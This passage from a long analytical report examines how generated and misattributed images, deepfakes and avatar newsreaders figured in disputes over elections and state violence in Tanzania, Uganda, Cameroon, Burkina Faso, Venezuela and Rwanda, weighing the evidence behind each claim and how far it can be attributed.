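The evidence for mass graves is less conclusive. CNN and CIR both examined satellite images of Kondo cemetery, north of Dar es Salaam, where local sources said protesters' bodies had been buried. The images show an area of ground that was disturbed between 2 and 5 November. CIR also noted a missing tree and probable funeral canopies, and described the activity as unusually high.

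Satellite images can show that soil has moved but not what lies beneath it, and CNN acknowledged that the exact reason for the digging was unclear. Caution was also necessary at Mwananyamala cemetery, another suspected site, where CIR found that the fresh earth was already visible on 24 October, five days before the protests.

The government commission rejected the Kondo allegation in April 2026. Its members visited the site, spoke to cemetery officials and consulted specialists in satellite imagery. They concluded that the site was an ordinary burial ground used partly for seasonal farming. The Citizen's *Commission dismisses mass grave claims in Kondo, Kunduchi* (2026) mentions no excavation, which would have been the most direct test. The images are real evidence of digging at a suspicious time, but they do not prove there is a mass grave.

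### The morgue video

The clearest official denial concerned a video of bodies covering the morgue floor at Mwananyamala hospital in Dar es Salaam. Kimambi posted it on 15 November and said a morgue official had leaked it. The health ministry responded that it "refutes the authenticity of the video, which was created by criminals with malicious intent", as quoted in The Chanzo's *Morning Briefing Tanzania News* (2025). The ministry also warned people that sharing such material was illegal. It does not mention AI in the quoted statement, and "created" could equally mean that someone had staged the scene.

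Several details support the video's authenticity. AFP's *Tanzania doctor describes bodies taken from morgue as fresh protests loom* (2025) explains that photographs of the hospital from 2014 helped confirm the location. Some of the sheets over the bodies carried the mark of the government's Medical Stores Department. Neither AFP nor the investigative group Bellingcat found signs of digital manipulation. A woman told CNN that she recognised her brother among the dead, after a search of the city's mortuaries that began on 1 November.

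Amnesty counted at least 70 bodies in the footage, while CIR confirmed only 15 in the material it examined because the way the bodies lay made a full count impossible. Despite the different counts, the evidence strongly supports the video's authenticity, which the ministry had disputed. The ministry did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

### The campaign against CNN

On 23 November the government's chief spokesman, Gerson Msigwa, called CNN's report "one-sided", "slanderous" and part of a campaign of "information warfare". The Chanzo's *Tanzania Slams CNN ‘Slander’ as ‘Information Warfare’ Over Post-Election Violence Report* (2025) records his complaint that CNN had worked remotely from "phone-captured pictures". This objection was weak because the government had barred foreign journalists from entering the country to cover the election. Msigwa also said that CNN had not sought an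 official response, but the network said it had sent detailed questions to him, the police and the health ministry. He attacked the evidence, as the health ministry had, but neither is reported to have claimed that it was made with AI.

Anonymous and paid accounts appear to have gone further, blaming protesters for the deaths and calling reports of police killings fake or foreign-funded. Piga Firimbi, the fact-checking project of the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored, counted about 30 hashtags and keywords with these messages between 20 November and 5 December 2025. At least seven targeted CNN or its correspondent Larry Madowo, according to the project's report *Suluhu, Power and Post-Election Propaganda*.

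The hashtag #RejectCNNLies, used by accounts that accused CNN of fabrication, first appeared on X at 7:45 a.m. on the day of Msigwa's press conference. Of its roughly 3,200 posts, only 105 were original and the rest were reposts or replies. One recurring graphic presented a photograph of an accidental fire in Uganda in 2020 as damage by Tanzanian protesters. Another post contained an AI-generated image of Madowo with Tanzanian activists.

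It is less certain who paid for the campaign. Piga Firimbi describes it as "seemingly bankrolled" by the Tanzanian state, and notes that many posts repeated Msigwa's vocabulary. Some of the accounts, apparently based in Kenya, had also promoted the Kenyan government. An influencer told the researchers that in such work a coordinator usually adds people to a WhatsApp group, supplies the graphics and hashtags, and tells them when to post. Political jobs pay 1,000 to 1,500 Kenyan shillings, or roughly $8 to $12. The influencer could not say who had started the Tanzanian hashtags.

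This is reasonable evidence of coordination but much weaker evidence of state funding. Reposts usually outnumber original posts on popular hashtags, and genuine supporters might repeat a spokesman's words without being told to. Piga Firimbi found no payment record or named official connecting the accounts to the government. Msigwa's statements can be attributed to the state, but the AI image of Madowo can only be attributed to unidentified accounts that took the state's side.

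### When officials did mention AI

The commission of inquiry made an explicit claim about AI on 23 April 2026, when it presented its findings to Hassan, who had appointed it. Its chairman, the retired chief justice Mohamed Chande Othman, said that some of the images circulating online were authentic, "while others [...] had been manipulated, using AI". He made the allegation while rejecting the claims of mass graves, according to Rukanga and Lasteck's BBC report, *More than 500 people killed in Tanzania election violence, inquiry finds*.

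The commission examined 450 still images and 880 video clips. The Biz Lens' *Tanzania weighs compensation, justice after commission presents findings of October 29 violence* (2026) reports that Othman said AI had been used both to alter material and to create entirely false content. His examples, however, were pictures of supposed mass graves and of bodies in plastic bags that came from unrelated events abroad. These were real pictures with false captions, not AI-generated images.

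A fellow commissioner, the retired general Paul Ignace Mella, was more specific in The Citizen's *Inquiry commission addresses Tanzania's election fatalities and viral images debate*. He said that someone had used AI to add people to some images, or to change backgrounds so that the scenes appeared to be in Dar es Salaam, and that other pictures had come from Kenya and Gaza. He also accepted that some footage was genuine and matched the places and incidents under investigation.

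Neither man identified a manipulated clip in these accounts, so outsiders cannot test the claim. The commission's full report might contain the details, but it was unpublished when Human Rights Watch's *Missed Opportunity on Tanzania Election Violence* (2026) appeared in early May. The commissioners were much more careful than the health ministry was in its denial, because they sorted material into genuine, misattributed and altered. But without a list of the items in each group, anyone who wants to dismiss a video can call it altered. This gives the government a version of the liar's dividend even though the commission accepted some of the evidence.

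Hassan complained of "a lot of information distortion" about the unrest (quoted in The Standard's *More than 500 killed in Tanzania poll violence*) and defended the security forces. Roque (2026) argues in *Et tu, Samia?*, a July opinion article, that a campaign of state denial was still shifting blame onto the victims. A second presidential commission had begun to identify suspects by late October, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania election violence probe enters suspect identification phase*. Nyeko writes that a year after the vote, nobody had been arrested for the human rights violations committed before and during it.

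### Fabricated images of the same events

The commission was right that false images were circulating. The best-documented example is an AI-generated video based on a photograph that Thomas Mukoya took for Reuters on 30 October at the Namanga border crossing with Kenya. The photograph shows a Tanzanian riot police officer walking past a vandalised campaign poster of Hassan. In the video, the officer sets the poster on fire. A caption on X presented the video as proof that even the police were tired of the ruling party.

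Africa Check's *Tanzania* found the original photograph with a reverse image search. In the video, the officer seems to hold flames in his bare hands, and his holster disappears or turns into something like a phone. Hassan's lips, slightly parted in the photograph, close by the end of the clip. Africa Check did not establish who made the video. Its message was hostile to the government, but that is not enough to attribute it to the opposition.

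A deepfake of Hassan appeared after CNN's report. In it, she seems to call Madowo a very good journalist and offer him her daughter in marriage. A fact-check carried by allAfrica found signs that AI had generated it. The deepfake seems more like satire than propaganda, though viewers could still mistake it for a real statement.

Other false material did not involve AI. According to allAfrica's *Tanzania*, a 2024 photograph of a protester in Kenya circulated as a scene from Tanzania, and the Kenyan newspaper the Star published it with a caption placing it in Dar es Salaam.

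None of these three fakes depicts a killing or a morgue. They show that Tanzanians had good reason to question what they saw online, but they don't indicate whether the Arusha or Mwananyamala footage is real.

### Uganda: warnings before and after the vote

Uganda held its election on 15 January 2026. The official result gave 71.61% of the vote to Yoweri Museveni, who has been president since 1986. Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer and opposition leader known as Bobi Wine, came second. As in Tanzania, an internet shutdown made it hard to report irregularities as they happened.

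Two weeks earlier Aminah Zawedde, the most senior civil servant at the information technology ministry, had warned of AI-generated videos and voices imitating candidates. She also said fabricated data had been presented as official election results. Muhairwe (2026), in *ICT Permanent Secretary Warns AI Misuse Could Undermine Elections*, quotes her advice to check material before sharing it: "Verification is not censorship; it is responsibility." She added that using AI to mislead the public could bring serious legal consequences.

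One deepfake from the campaign fits her description, although it imitated a journalist rather than a candidate and favoured the government. In it, Madowo appears to tell Ugandans that Bobi Wine relied on "emotion rather than clear policy". The footage came from a real video of 21 November 2025, in which Madowo thanked Tanzanians in Swahili for their help with his reporting on the killings. Someone had replaced his voice with English audio, probably made with AI. allAfrica's *Uganda* reports more than 58,000 views and does not identify who made the clip. The caption suggested that Madowo was reporting in Museveni's favour, but nothing in the fact-check connects the clip to the state or the ruling party. The clip attacked a candidate's competence and made no claim about how the vote was conducted.

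### The video of pre-marked ballots

After the vote, Kyagulanyi posted a video that he said showed election officials at a polling station in the west of the country marking every ballot paper for Museveni. He was alleging ballot stuffing and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The African Mirror's *Uganda prepares for Museveni inauguration amid video evidence of electoral fraud* says that the government had not answered its request for comment or addressed the allegation of pre-marked ballots. The article doesn't identify the polling station's location more precisely or describe any independent check of the footage. It also names the wrong chair of the African Union Commission, so it is not strong evidence of what the authorities did or did not say.

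The closest thing to an official reply came on 19 January, when the Electoral Commission warned that "staged or manufactured fabrications", including videos and photographs of the election, were circulating on social media. It advised people to check material with official and credible sources, and warned that sharing false content could lead to charges under computer misuse law. The advisory, reported in People Daily's *Electoral Commission of Uganda warns public against fake content amid 2026 elections* (2026), did not identify any video or mention AI. It may have referred to Kyagulanyi's clip, other material or both.

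A similar video had already circulated in Tanzania. TNX Africa's *Tanzanian Mange Kimambi shares video allegedly showing election polling clerks marking votes* reports on footage, also unconfirmed, of several officials apparently ticking ballot papers. Anyone checking the Ugandan clip would therefore have to rule out old or foreign footage before looking for traces of AI. The candidates' names, if legible on the ballots, might identify the country and year. The polling station would be harder to identify indoors, but a visible form or recognisable official could help. Investigators could then compare the number of marked ballots with the result declared there. Until someone does this, the Ugandan video remains an allegation of fraud, and the commission's advisory is not evidence that it is fake.

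## Cameroon and Burkina Faso: generated images of a popular leader

In Cameroon and Burkina Faso, generated media made a leader look popular, whereas the dispute in Tanzania and Uganda was over footage that embarrassed the government. President Paul Biya of Cameroon, who was 92, posted a partly AI-generated campaign video while he was in Europe and his rivals were holding rallies. Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who rules Burkina Faso without elections, appears in hundreds of clips in which pop stars sing his praises. Biya's video came from his official account, but the Traoré clips come from many accounts, often in other countries, and it is much harder to establish who is behind them.

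### Biya's campaign video

Campaigning for Cameroon's presidential election of 12 October 2025 opened on 27 September. President Paul Biya, in power since 1982 and the world's oldest head of state, had left a few days earlier for what his office called a "brief private stay" in Europe. He published an AI-generated campaign video on X on the first day of the campaign, while his ministers campaigned for him around the country, according to BBC Pidgin's *Paul Biya use AI-generated video to market imsef* (2025).

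*Cameroon's Biya launches AI-powered re-election bid* (Atabong, 2025) describes a two-minute montage of simulated backdrops, idealised crowds and near-perfect renderings of construction projects. In it, Biya signs documents and looks livelier than he does at his rare public appearances. Other generated scenes support the message that he puts young people and women first.

The video can be attributed to Biya's campaign because it appeared on his official account, though its maker is unknown. Neither report mentions whether it carried an AI label. Many viewers recognised the generated scenes at once, so fewer people than usual would have been deceived if it had no label.

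The shots of Biya himself are harder to classify because Atabong does not specify how they were made. If a model generated his movements, they are a deepfake made by his own team. If an editor chose energetic moments from old recordings, they are edited video. CIVICUS Lens' *Cameroon* reports that in October 2024, amid speculation that Biya had died, the government banned discussion of the president's health on grounds of national security. Journalists therefore could not safely challenge the portrayal of Biya as vigorous and fit for office.

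The crowds in the video implied that Biya had mass support, but it contained no reported claims about turnout or the conduct of the vote. Many Cameroonians pointed out that the pictures did not match reality. Julien Essome Elockiss wrote under Biya's Facebook post that there was a problem if "we cannot take real images for our campaign". Others mocked the video as "metaverse politics".

The video may not have reached many of the young voters it was meant to impress. Biya had begun posting daily on Facebook and X before the campaign, but a media researcher, Rostant Tane, told the BBC that 95% of young people relied on WhatsApp, where the presidency was almost absent. The video came from one of Biya's accounts, and a communication lecturer said many people knew he did not write the posts himself.

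### The rally in Maroua

On 7 October, five days before the vote, Biya spoke at a stadium in Maroua, in the Far North region. AFP journalists estimated the crowd at several hundred, according to Channels Television's *92-Year-Old Paul Biya Makes First Election Campaign Appearance In Cameroon* (2025). Two days earlier, thousands of people in Douala had waited for hours in the rain to see his main challenger, Issa Tchiroma Bakary.

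BBC News' *Can the world's oldest president keep his title* (2025) reports that when Biya returned, a backlash over the video "saw him rush north". The trip followed the backlash, but the article cites nobody in the campaign on his motive. He also had an electoral reason to go, since the region has many votes and two of his rivals, Tchiroma and Bello Bouba Maigari, were former ministers from the north who had left the government to run against him. The criticism may have hastened a trip he would have made anyway.

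A real crowd can also make a leader look more popular than he is, and paying people to attend is an older method than generating images. Young people at rallies told DW that someone had paid them to attend, according to Eyong (2025), in *Will 92-year-old Biya win Cameroon's presidency again?*.

### The accusation against the Social Democratic Front

The opposition Social Democratic Front (SDF) is also accused of using generated crowds, in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *AI-Generated Disinformation Used in 2025 Cameroon Presidential Election*, states that political parties, "including the opposition Social Democratic Front", fabricated large crowds at campaign events and that the images spread widely.

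This is weak evidence. The summary is marked as AI-written, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database's contents as its official view. The entry mentions an article with specific examples but does not itself identify any image, account, rally or date. It names only an opposition party, although its wording implies that others did the same.

The SDF drew at least one real crowd. Hilltopvoices' *Campaign Pulse 2025* (2025), a local report with a favourable tone, describes the party's candidate, Joshua Osih, addressing a packed school field in Kumba on 28 September. The party could still have faked a crowd at another event. Testing the accusation would require the disputed image and independent photographs of the same event. Without them, the accusation cannot support the claim that government and opposition behaved alike, whereas Biya's video is well documented.

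### The disputed result

Official results announced on 27 October gave Biya 53.7% and Tchiroma 35.2%, on a turnout of 57.8%. Tchiroma had already claimed victory with 55%, based on his party's monitoring of around 80% of the electorate. Even if he had won no votes among the other 20%, that would have given him about 44% nationally, well above the official 35.2%, so either his party's tally or the official count was badly wrong.

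A coalition of eight Cameroonian civil society groups reported attempted ballot stuffing, unequal distribution of ballot papers and dead people on the electoral roll, according to CIVICUS Lens. The Constitutional Council, whose members are all ruling-party appointees, rejected every petition against the result. Observers from the African Union and the Economic Community of Central African States found that the election had largely met international standards. International IDEA's *Cameroon* (2025) contrasts their verdict with that of domestic monitors and counts at least 48 deaths in the violence after the vote.

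None of these arguments about the count involves the video. The authorities had done far more to shape the result in July, when the electoral body barred Maurice Kamto, the 2018 runner-up, from running because of a dispute over which faction of his party could nominate a candidate.

### What the Traoré clips show

Traoré seized power in Burkina Faso on 30 September 2022 and promised to restore democracy within two years, but an amended charter extended the military-led transition by five years from July 2024, according to State Media Monitor's *Burkina Faso*. The country now has no legal political parties and no independent electoral commission. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* quotes Traoré telling a state broadcaster in April 2026 that "Democracy isn't for us."

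The best-known clips are music videos titled "God Protect Ibrahim Traoré". Generated versions of Beyoncé, Rihanna, Eminem and R. Kelly sing to Traoré or pray for him, often among explosions and cheering crowds. France 24's *Hundreds of deepfake music videos are celebrating the president of Burkina Faso* (2025) describes the videos as crude, with a deformed face in one crowd and unreadable letters on a banner.

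Other clips show Traoré saying things he never said. In one, he tells the International Monetary Fund that it owes Africa for colonial gold. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* cites specialists who judged another speech almost certainly AI-generated. AI-generated newsreaders also announce achievements that never happened. Dubawa's *Inside the AI-driven propaganda elevating Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traore* lists a new line of aircraft and smartphones, the repayment of the national debt and a meeting that Donald Trump had begged for.

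The most thoroughly checked video of a vast crowd was real footage of a protest against Serbia's government, not AI. Accounts on X shared it after a real solidarity rally in Ouagadougou on 30 April 2025 and said the march was for Traoré, but the building in the background is St Mark's Church in Belgrade. According to BBC's *Deepfakes, celebrities, and fake news used to glorify the junta leader* (2025), one user placed the march in France, and a Ghanaian blogger said it was in South Africa and stood by his claim after the BBC corrected him. In *The social media accounts using AI videos to amplify pro-Traore propaganda*, Oluwafemi (2025) traced footage of Traoré's supposed housing estates to a state building programme in Algeria.

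The false crowds exaggerate Traoré's popularity, but he also has real supporters. *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré* (Olaigbe, 2026) reports that thousands gathered in the capital on 30 September 2026 to celebrate the fourth anniversary of his coup.

YouTube marked the music videos France 24 examined as "altered or synthetic content", but the label did little good once people reposted them elsewhere. Nancy Blaq, a Ghanaian influencer with 2.7 million followers, posted the Beyoncé version on Facebook as a report of a real concert at Madison Square Garden. Other viewers knew the clips were fake and did not mind. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* quotes a comment under one invented speech: "If this is AI, then let AI lead us."

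Most of this material contains no claims about any vote, but a few clips contain arguments against voting. In one music video, an AI-generated Rihanna calls for "five more years of soldier's rule", the length of the extension. Two days after Uganda's election of January 2026, a Facebook page called The Broadcasting Tower posted a fake 15-minute speech in which Traoré urges young Africans to bypass elections, which he dismisses as "democratic rituals". Dubawa's *Traore's video addressing African youth after Uganda election, AI-generated* (2026) found that the post drew more than 1,800 reactions and 269 reshares within five days, a modest reach compared with the most popular songs.

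### How many people saw them

Several newsrooms measured parts of the output, mostly in 2025.

| Source | What it covers | Views |
|---|---|---|
| France 24 | 294 fake music videos on 127 YouTube channels | 8.6 million |
| New Lines Magazine | The ten most viewed videos on each of five YouTube channels | 5.2 million |
| New Lines Magazine | The 100 most viewed TikTok videos about Traoré and two rival Sudanese commanders | 144 million |
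| BBC, citing Code for Africa | A false claim about Russian special forces, spread by 165 Facebook accounts | 10.9 million |

These figures should not be added together, because some of the videos may overlap, one person can account for many views, and the TikTok total isn't broken down by leader. The Facebook figure is for a false claim rather than a set of AI-generated clips.

Views were also concentrated on a few videos. One R. Kelly video had 1.9 million views when France 24 counted, more than a fifth of the total. The other 293 videos averaged about 23,000 each.

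Much of the audience was abroad. Nearly all the music videos are in English, though Burkina Faso is French-speaking. The BBC reported that Nigeria and Kenya were among the ten countries with the most posts about Traoré on X. The Lowy Institute's *How Burkina Faso's strongman became Indo-Pacific's unlikely hero* records a sudden influx of Traoré content in Vanuatu, Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands from early April, and in Indonesia from late June. None of these counts measures how many people in Burkina Faso saw the clips, which one would need to know to judge their effect on Traoré's hold on power.

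### Creators working for money

The most direct evidence concerns individual creators. Oguji Nnamdi Kenneth, a 33-year-old Nigerian who made an R. Kelly video, told the BBC that he admired Traoré and had earned $2,000 from YouTube views. He said people should know the video was AI and that he was not trying to deceive anyone. France 24 interviewed the Nigerian behind the channel with the most popular R. Kelly clip, very probably the same man. He said he had started out of admiration and began charging about $1,000 a video when others asked for similar ones. He did not answer questions about who his clients were.

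His two sources of income suggest different motives. The BBC reported that the video had 1.8 million views, so $2,000 works out at roughly $1.10 per thousand. At that rate, all 294 videos France 24 counted would have earned about $9,500, or $75 per channel. Advertising could easily reward the few creators with a hit, and the hope of one might attract the rest, since the clips are cheap to make. But a client who paid $1,000 for a video would need about 900,000 views to recover the money. Few videos came close to that, so some clients may have had other aims, such as publicity for Traoré or themselves. This is a rough calculation based on one creator's own account of his earnings.

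HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* found signs of a commercial motive behind the fake speeches. Two YouTube channels, Black Rebellion and Univers Inspirant, gave their location as France and ran advertisements in their videos. Of Univers Inspirant's 112 videos, 106 featured Traoré and the other six praised past and present French leaders. HumAngle treats those six as a clue to the channel's origin. They are also a clue to its motives, since a committed opponent of French influence would be unlikely to make them.

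HumAngle also concluded that these channels and a third belonged to one coordinated network, but this is less certain. The conclusion relies partly on AI models that compared the style of the scripts and descriptions. If AI also wrote those texts, they could sound alike even if different people ordered them. A channel's owner can also disguise its location.

Some people made money from the trend without relying on Traoré's popularity. New Lines Magazine found several accounts selling courses on how to profit from viral AI videos.

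### Is the state behind them?

Some writers treat the clips as the government's work. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Burkina Faso* (2025) attributes them to "the regime's propaganda forces" but offers no evidence for the connection. Olaigbe likewise writes that Traoré has used deepfakes to hide his record. The investigations that traced individual clips found no payment, instruction or account run by officials, any of which would be convincing proof.

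The timing gives some support to the idea. On 25 April 2025 the Ghanaian rapper Sarkodie posted "God Protect Ibrahim Traoré" on X. Two days later Burkina Faso's official news agency cited the post as evidence that Traoré was "worshipped around the world", and on 30 April the authorities held a global day of support. Most of the music videos appeared in early May.

But France 24 found that the first versions had appeared in March, before Sarkodie's post and the state's publicity drive. Interest in Traoré also surged in April because the American general Michael Langley told a Senate hearing that the proceeds of Burkina Faso's gold were protecting the junta. Many accounts took this as a sign that the United States planned to remove Traoré. Creators chasing a popular subject would have produced much the same timeline as a government campaign, so the state may have joined a trend it did not start.

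Samba Dialimpa Badji, a disinformation researcher in Norway, told France 24 that the campaign was clearly coordinated, but acknowledged that he could not prove the government was behind it. He said the government had previously relied on influencers rather than large numbers of AI videos. The 165 Facebook accounts in Code for Africa's data are better evidence of coordination, because they posted identical messages. But those messages spread a false story about Russian troops, and do not show who commissioned the songs.

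A stronger link to the state is an online group called BIR-C, whose name translates as Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions. In eNCA's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta*, an unnamed Burkinabè communications specialist told AFP that some people sharing the clips worked for BIR-C and others did it for money. The specialist identified the group's leader as Ibrahima Maiga, an activist based in the United States.

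Reporters Without Borders (RSF) published an investigation of BIR-C in July 2026. It concluded that the group was organised, that the authorities were directly involved and that one member was a serving minister, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso* (2026). PlaneteAfrique's *Désinformation au Burkina* (2026) reports that RSF also alleges that the defence minister, Célestin Simporé, ordered the fabrication of a rumour. These findings make state direction more plausible, because they describe officials with the means and willingness to spread falsehoods. But they concern the harassment of journalists and pro-government propaganda in general. Together with AFP's anonymous source, they support at most the claim that people working for the government helped to circulate clips that others may have made.

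### The Russian connection

Russia is Traoré's main foreign ally and has an interest in his reputation. Well before the wave of music videos, DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (2024) documented at least eight accounts that apparently used AI narration and scripts, and one account with several such videos praising Traoré. In May 2025, a Facebook page presenting itself as the African service of the Russian channel Rossiya 1 shared the fake Beyoncé song.

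Beyond that, the evidence is mostly opinion. An analyst quoted by Oluwafemi blames a "Russian troll factory" without identifying any account. Dubawa suggests that African Initiative, a Russian organisation active in the region, may have used AI to promote Traoré. AFP's sources disagree. The Burkinabè specialist ruled out direct Russian links to BIR-C and said that Russia amplified messages that suited it. The Nigerian journalist Philip Obaji said that media in Burkina Faso and Togo had taken money from agents linked to Russia to relay such campaigns.

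A Timbuktu Institute study, reported in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), found that Russia's Africa Corps was using AI propaganda in neighboring Mali at a far more sophisticated level than the jihadist groups there. The finding shows that Russia has this capability in the region, but not who made the Burkina Faso clips.

The available evidence is consistent with a mix of admirers, people earning money, and pro-government or pro-Russian accounts that helped spread popular clips. How much each group contributed is unknown.

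### Replacing a campaign, or doing without a vote

Biya's rivals were drawing crowds that voters could see for themselves, so the generated crowd in his video drew attention to his absence. Because the video came from his own account, the ridicule fell on him. He still won officially, with the help of institutions that his party controlled. The video was a poor substitute for a rally, but the episode does not show that it cost him power.

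Traoré faces no rival candidate whose rallies might embarrass him. His government can disown a clumsy deepfake posted from Lagos, so it does him little harm, and a successful one improves his image at no cost to the state. Mathieu Pellerin, a Sahel analyst at the International Crisis Group, told France 24 that the clips probably served to hide Traoré's security failures and make diplomatic isolation less likely. He thought Traoré was undeniably popular abroad but seemed to be losing support at home.

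There is no election that could confirm or refute this, and critics inside the country take serious risks. CPJ's *Moussa Sareba* describes a reporter who also helped run a radio station's Facebook page. On 30 July 2025, a post on the page called the government a "junta". Police took Sareba from his office eleven days later, and his family has had no proof since that he is alive.

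## Venezuela and Rwanda: invented newsreaders and invented supporters

Unlike the music videos praising Traoré, which used famous faces, two earlier campaigns used invented people. In Venezuela in 2023, AI-generated newsreaders with American accents said the country's economy was in better shape than the media claimed. In Rwanda in 2024, hundreds of accounts on X praised President Paul Kagame and attacked his critics, partly in posts written by ChatGPT. In both countries, the messages suited the government but appeared to come from someone else.

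### House of News

In February 2023, two advertisements styled as reports from a news outlet called House of News began to appear on YouTube. The presenters, Noah and Daren, argued that Venezuela's economy was "not really destroyed". Noah pointed to crowded beaches over Carnival, while Daren cited revenue from the Caribbean Series, a baseball tournament, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023). Crowded beaches on a public holiday are compatible with widespread poverty. No official figures existed for the baseball revenue, according to The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023).

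A third presenter, Emma, covered politics and linked the opposition's recently dissolved interim government to the alleged mismanagement of $152 million. The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023) quotes her conclusion that "Venezuelans do not actually feel there is any opposition to the government". The presidential election was more than a year away, and none of these reports made a claim about voting.

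The presenters came from Synthesia, a London company. Customers pick an avatar from its catalogue and type a script, and the software produces a video with matching speech and lip movements. Vice put the price at $30 a month. Real actors had modelled for the avatars, but viewers were not supposed to recognise them, so "generated media" describes the clips better than "deepfakes".

Venezuelan state television was broadcasting the videos by 21 February, when Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) appeared. The state channel VTV showed the baseball report, and its presenter Barry Cartaya said people were discussing the figures "in the United States and a large part of Latin America", according to an AFP story in the Buenos Aires Times. The YouTube channel was called House of News en Español, although Noah and Daren spoke English. This suggests that the videos were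 aimed at Venezuelans and that the accents were meant to make the reports seem foreign. VTV could then present them as evidence of how outsiders saw the country.

VTV, the state broadcaster, aired the clips, but it is less clear who wrote the scripts or paid for the advertisements. President Nicolás Maduro bristled at the suggestion that his government was responsible. "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence," he said, and then did an impression of a robot. He neither clearly denied responsibility nor admitted it. A year later Caracas Chronicles called the clips government-sponsored, which is plausible given VTV's enthusiasm for them, but the evidence about who made them does not establish it.

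### How the newsreaders were exposed

The Spanish newspaper El País used a study by Cazadores de Fake News, a Venezuelan organisation that investigates disinformation, to expose the presenters. *Artificial Intelligence, the Venezuelan Regime's New Scam*, an article in the US military magazine Diálogo Américas, describes the collaboration between the newspaper and the organisation. Noah and Daren were unusually easy to identify because anyone could find their faces in Synthesia's catalogue. Other customers had also used Synthesia avatars for propaganda, including clips in which supposed Americans urged support for Burkina Faso's junta.

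Synthesia reported the videos to YouTube, which removed them. In March YouTube suspended five accounts that had shared such material, including House of News. By then the videos had hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube and had spread on TikTok, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. VTV's viewers had also seen them. A company can enforce its rules only against its own customers, and only after someone notices a violation. Stock faces made the videos easier to spot in 2023, but a newsreader generated from a written description with a current video model would not appear in any catalogue.

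### The 2024 tally sheets

Venezuela held its presidential election on 28 July 2024. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with 52% of the vote, against 43% for the opposition candidate, Edmundo González. Unlike in earlier elections, it did not publish results for individual polling stations.

The opposition published its own evidence within days. Each Venezuelan voting machine prints a tally sheet when voting closes, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. The sheet carries a phone-scannable code and the signatures of polling staff and witnesses. Opposition volunteers collected sheets from more than 80% of the machines, scanned them and put them online. These sheets showed about 7.3 million votes for González, or 67%, and about 3.3 million for Maduro.

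The official national total for González was about 5.3 million votes, two million fewer than the opposition had already counted from an incomplete set of tally sheets. The missing sheets cannot explain the difference, because adding them could only increase his total. So either the opposition had forged sheets on an enormous scale or the official result was false.

Officials alleged that the opposition's tally sheets were forged, and prosecutors sought González's arrest on charges that included falsifying public documents. Forging the full set would have been much harder than altering one sheet in an image editor. A forger would have needed about 25,000 sheets, each with a working code and plausible signatures, and people who had been present at each polling station could check the figures. The ruling party's witnesses were also entitled to copies, so the party could have published conflicting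 sheets, and the electoral council could have released its own results for each voting machine. A United Nations panel of experts examined a sample of the opposition's sheets and found that they had the security features of genuine ones.

Viewers of House of News could judge its reports only by a presenter's apparent nationality and profession. But readers of the tally sheets could look up their own polling station, so they did not have to trust the opposition.

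### Newsreaders the police could not arrest

Journalists who reported on the dispute faced arrest. By mid-August the authorities had detained nine journalists since the election and charged four with terrorism, according to Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* (2024). The independent outlets Caracas Chronicles and Efecto Cocuyo stopped putting reporters' names on articles.

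On 13 August a coalition of more than a dozen independent outlets launched Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet"), a series of short news videos (Latin America Reports, *Operation Retweet*). Its two presenters, El Pana ("the friend") and La Chama ("the girl"), are AI-generated. Carlos Huertas, director of Connectas, the Colombia-based organisation behind the project, told Reuters that AI would be the "face" of the information his colleagues published (*Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown*, 2024). A month later, according to a radio report by Rueda (2024), about 20 news sites were carrying the four-minute programme, which real journalists scripted.

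Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024) compared Operación Retuit's avatars with the previous year's pro-government newsreaders. The technology was similar, but Operación Retuit's organisers said openly that their presenters were not real. They used the avatars to hide the identity of people the state might jail, and the participating outlets took responsibility for the content.

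The avatars only partly protected journalists, because reporters still had to gather the news. CPJ's *In post-election Venezuela, journalist jailings reach record high, media goes underground* (2024) describes reporters who went to opposition marches without notebooks and posed as members of the crowd. Some had to check in with their editors every 20 minutes.

### Fake newscasts for a new president

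Pro-government newscasts have since returned on a much larger scale. US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In March, Cazadores de Fake News described a network promoting her, which it called Hispan Online. The network used dozens of websites and social media accounts that posed as independent regional outlets. In one month it produced 11,391 articles and its YouTube videos drew more than 47 million views, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy* (2026).

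Some of the videos ran as advertisements in Venezuela, so the view count partly reflects ad spending. The investigators traced the network to an Argentine firm, but this does not establish that the Venezuelan state was the client. The videos were described as "fake newscasts", which could have used actors or voice-overs instead of AI-generated presenters. The network resembles House of News in its invented outlet and paid distribution.

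### Rwanda's pro-Kagame network

The Rwandan campaign used text more than video. Kagame, president since 2000, won more than 99% of the vote in the election of 15 July 2024, after the authorities barred two of his strongest opponents from running.

Seven weeks before the election, the journalism network Forbidden Stories and its partners published Rwanda Classified, an investigation into the suspicious death of the journalist John Williams Ntwali and the government's treatment of its critics. A wave of hostile posts on X followed, which led researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina to a coordinated network. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) described the network that June, and the lead researcher, Morgan Wack, summarises the findings in *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (The Conversation, 2024). The network had at least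 464 accounts, many of them active since January, and had produced more than 650,000 messages.

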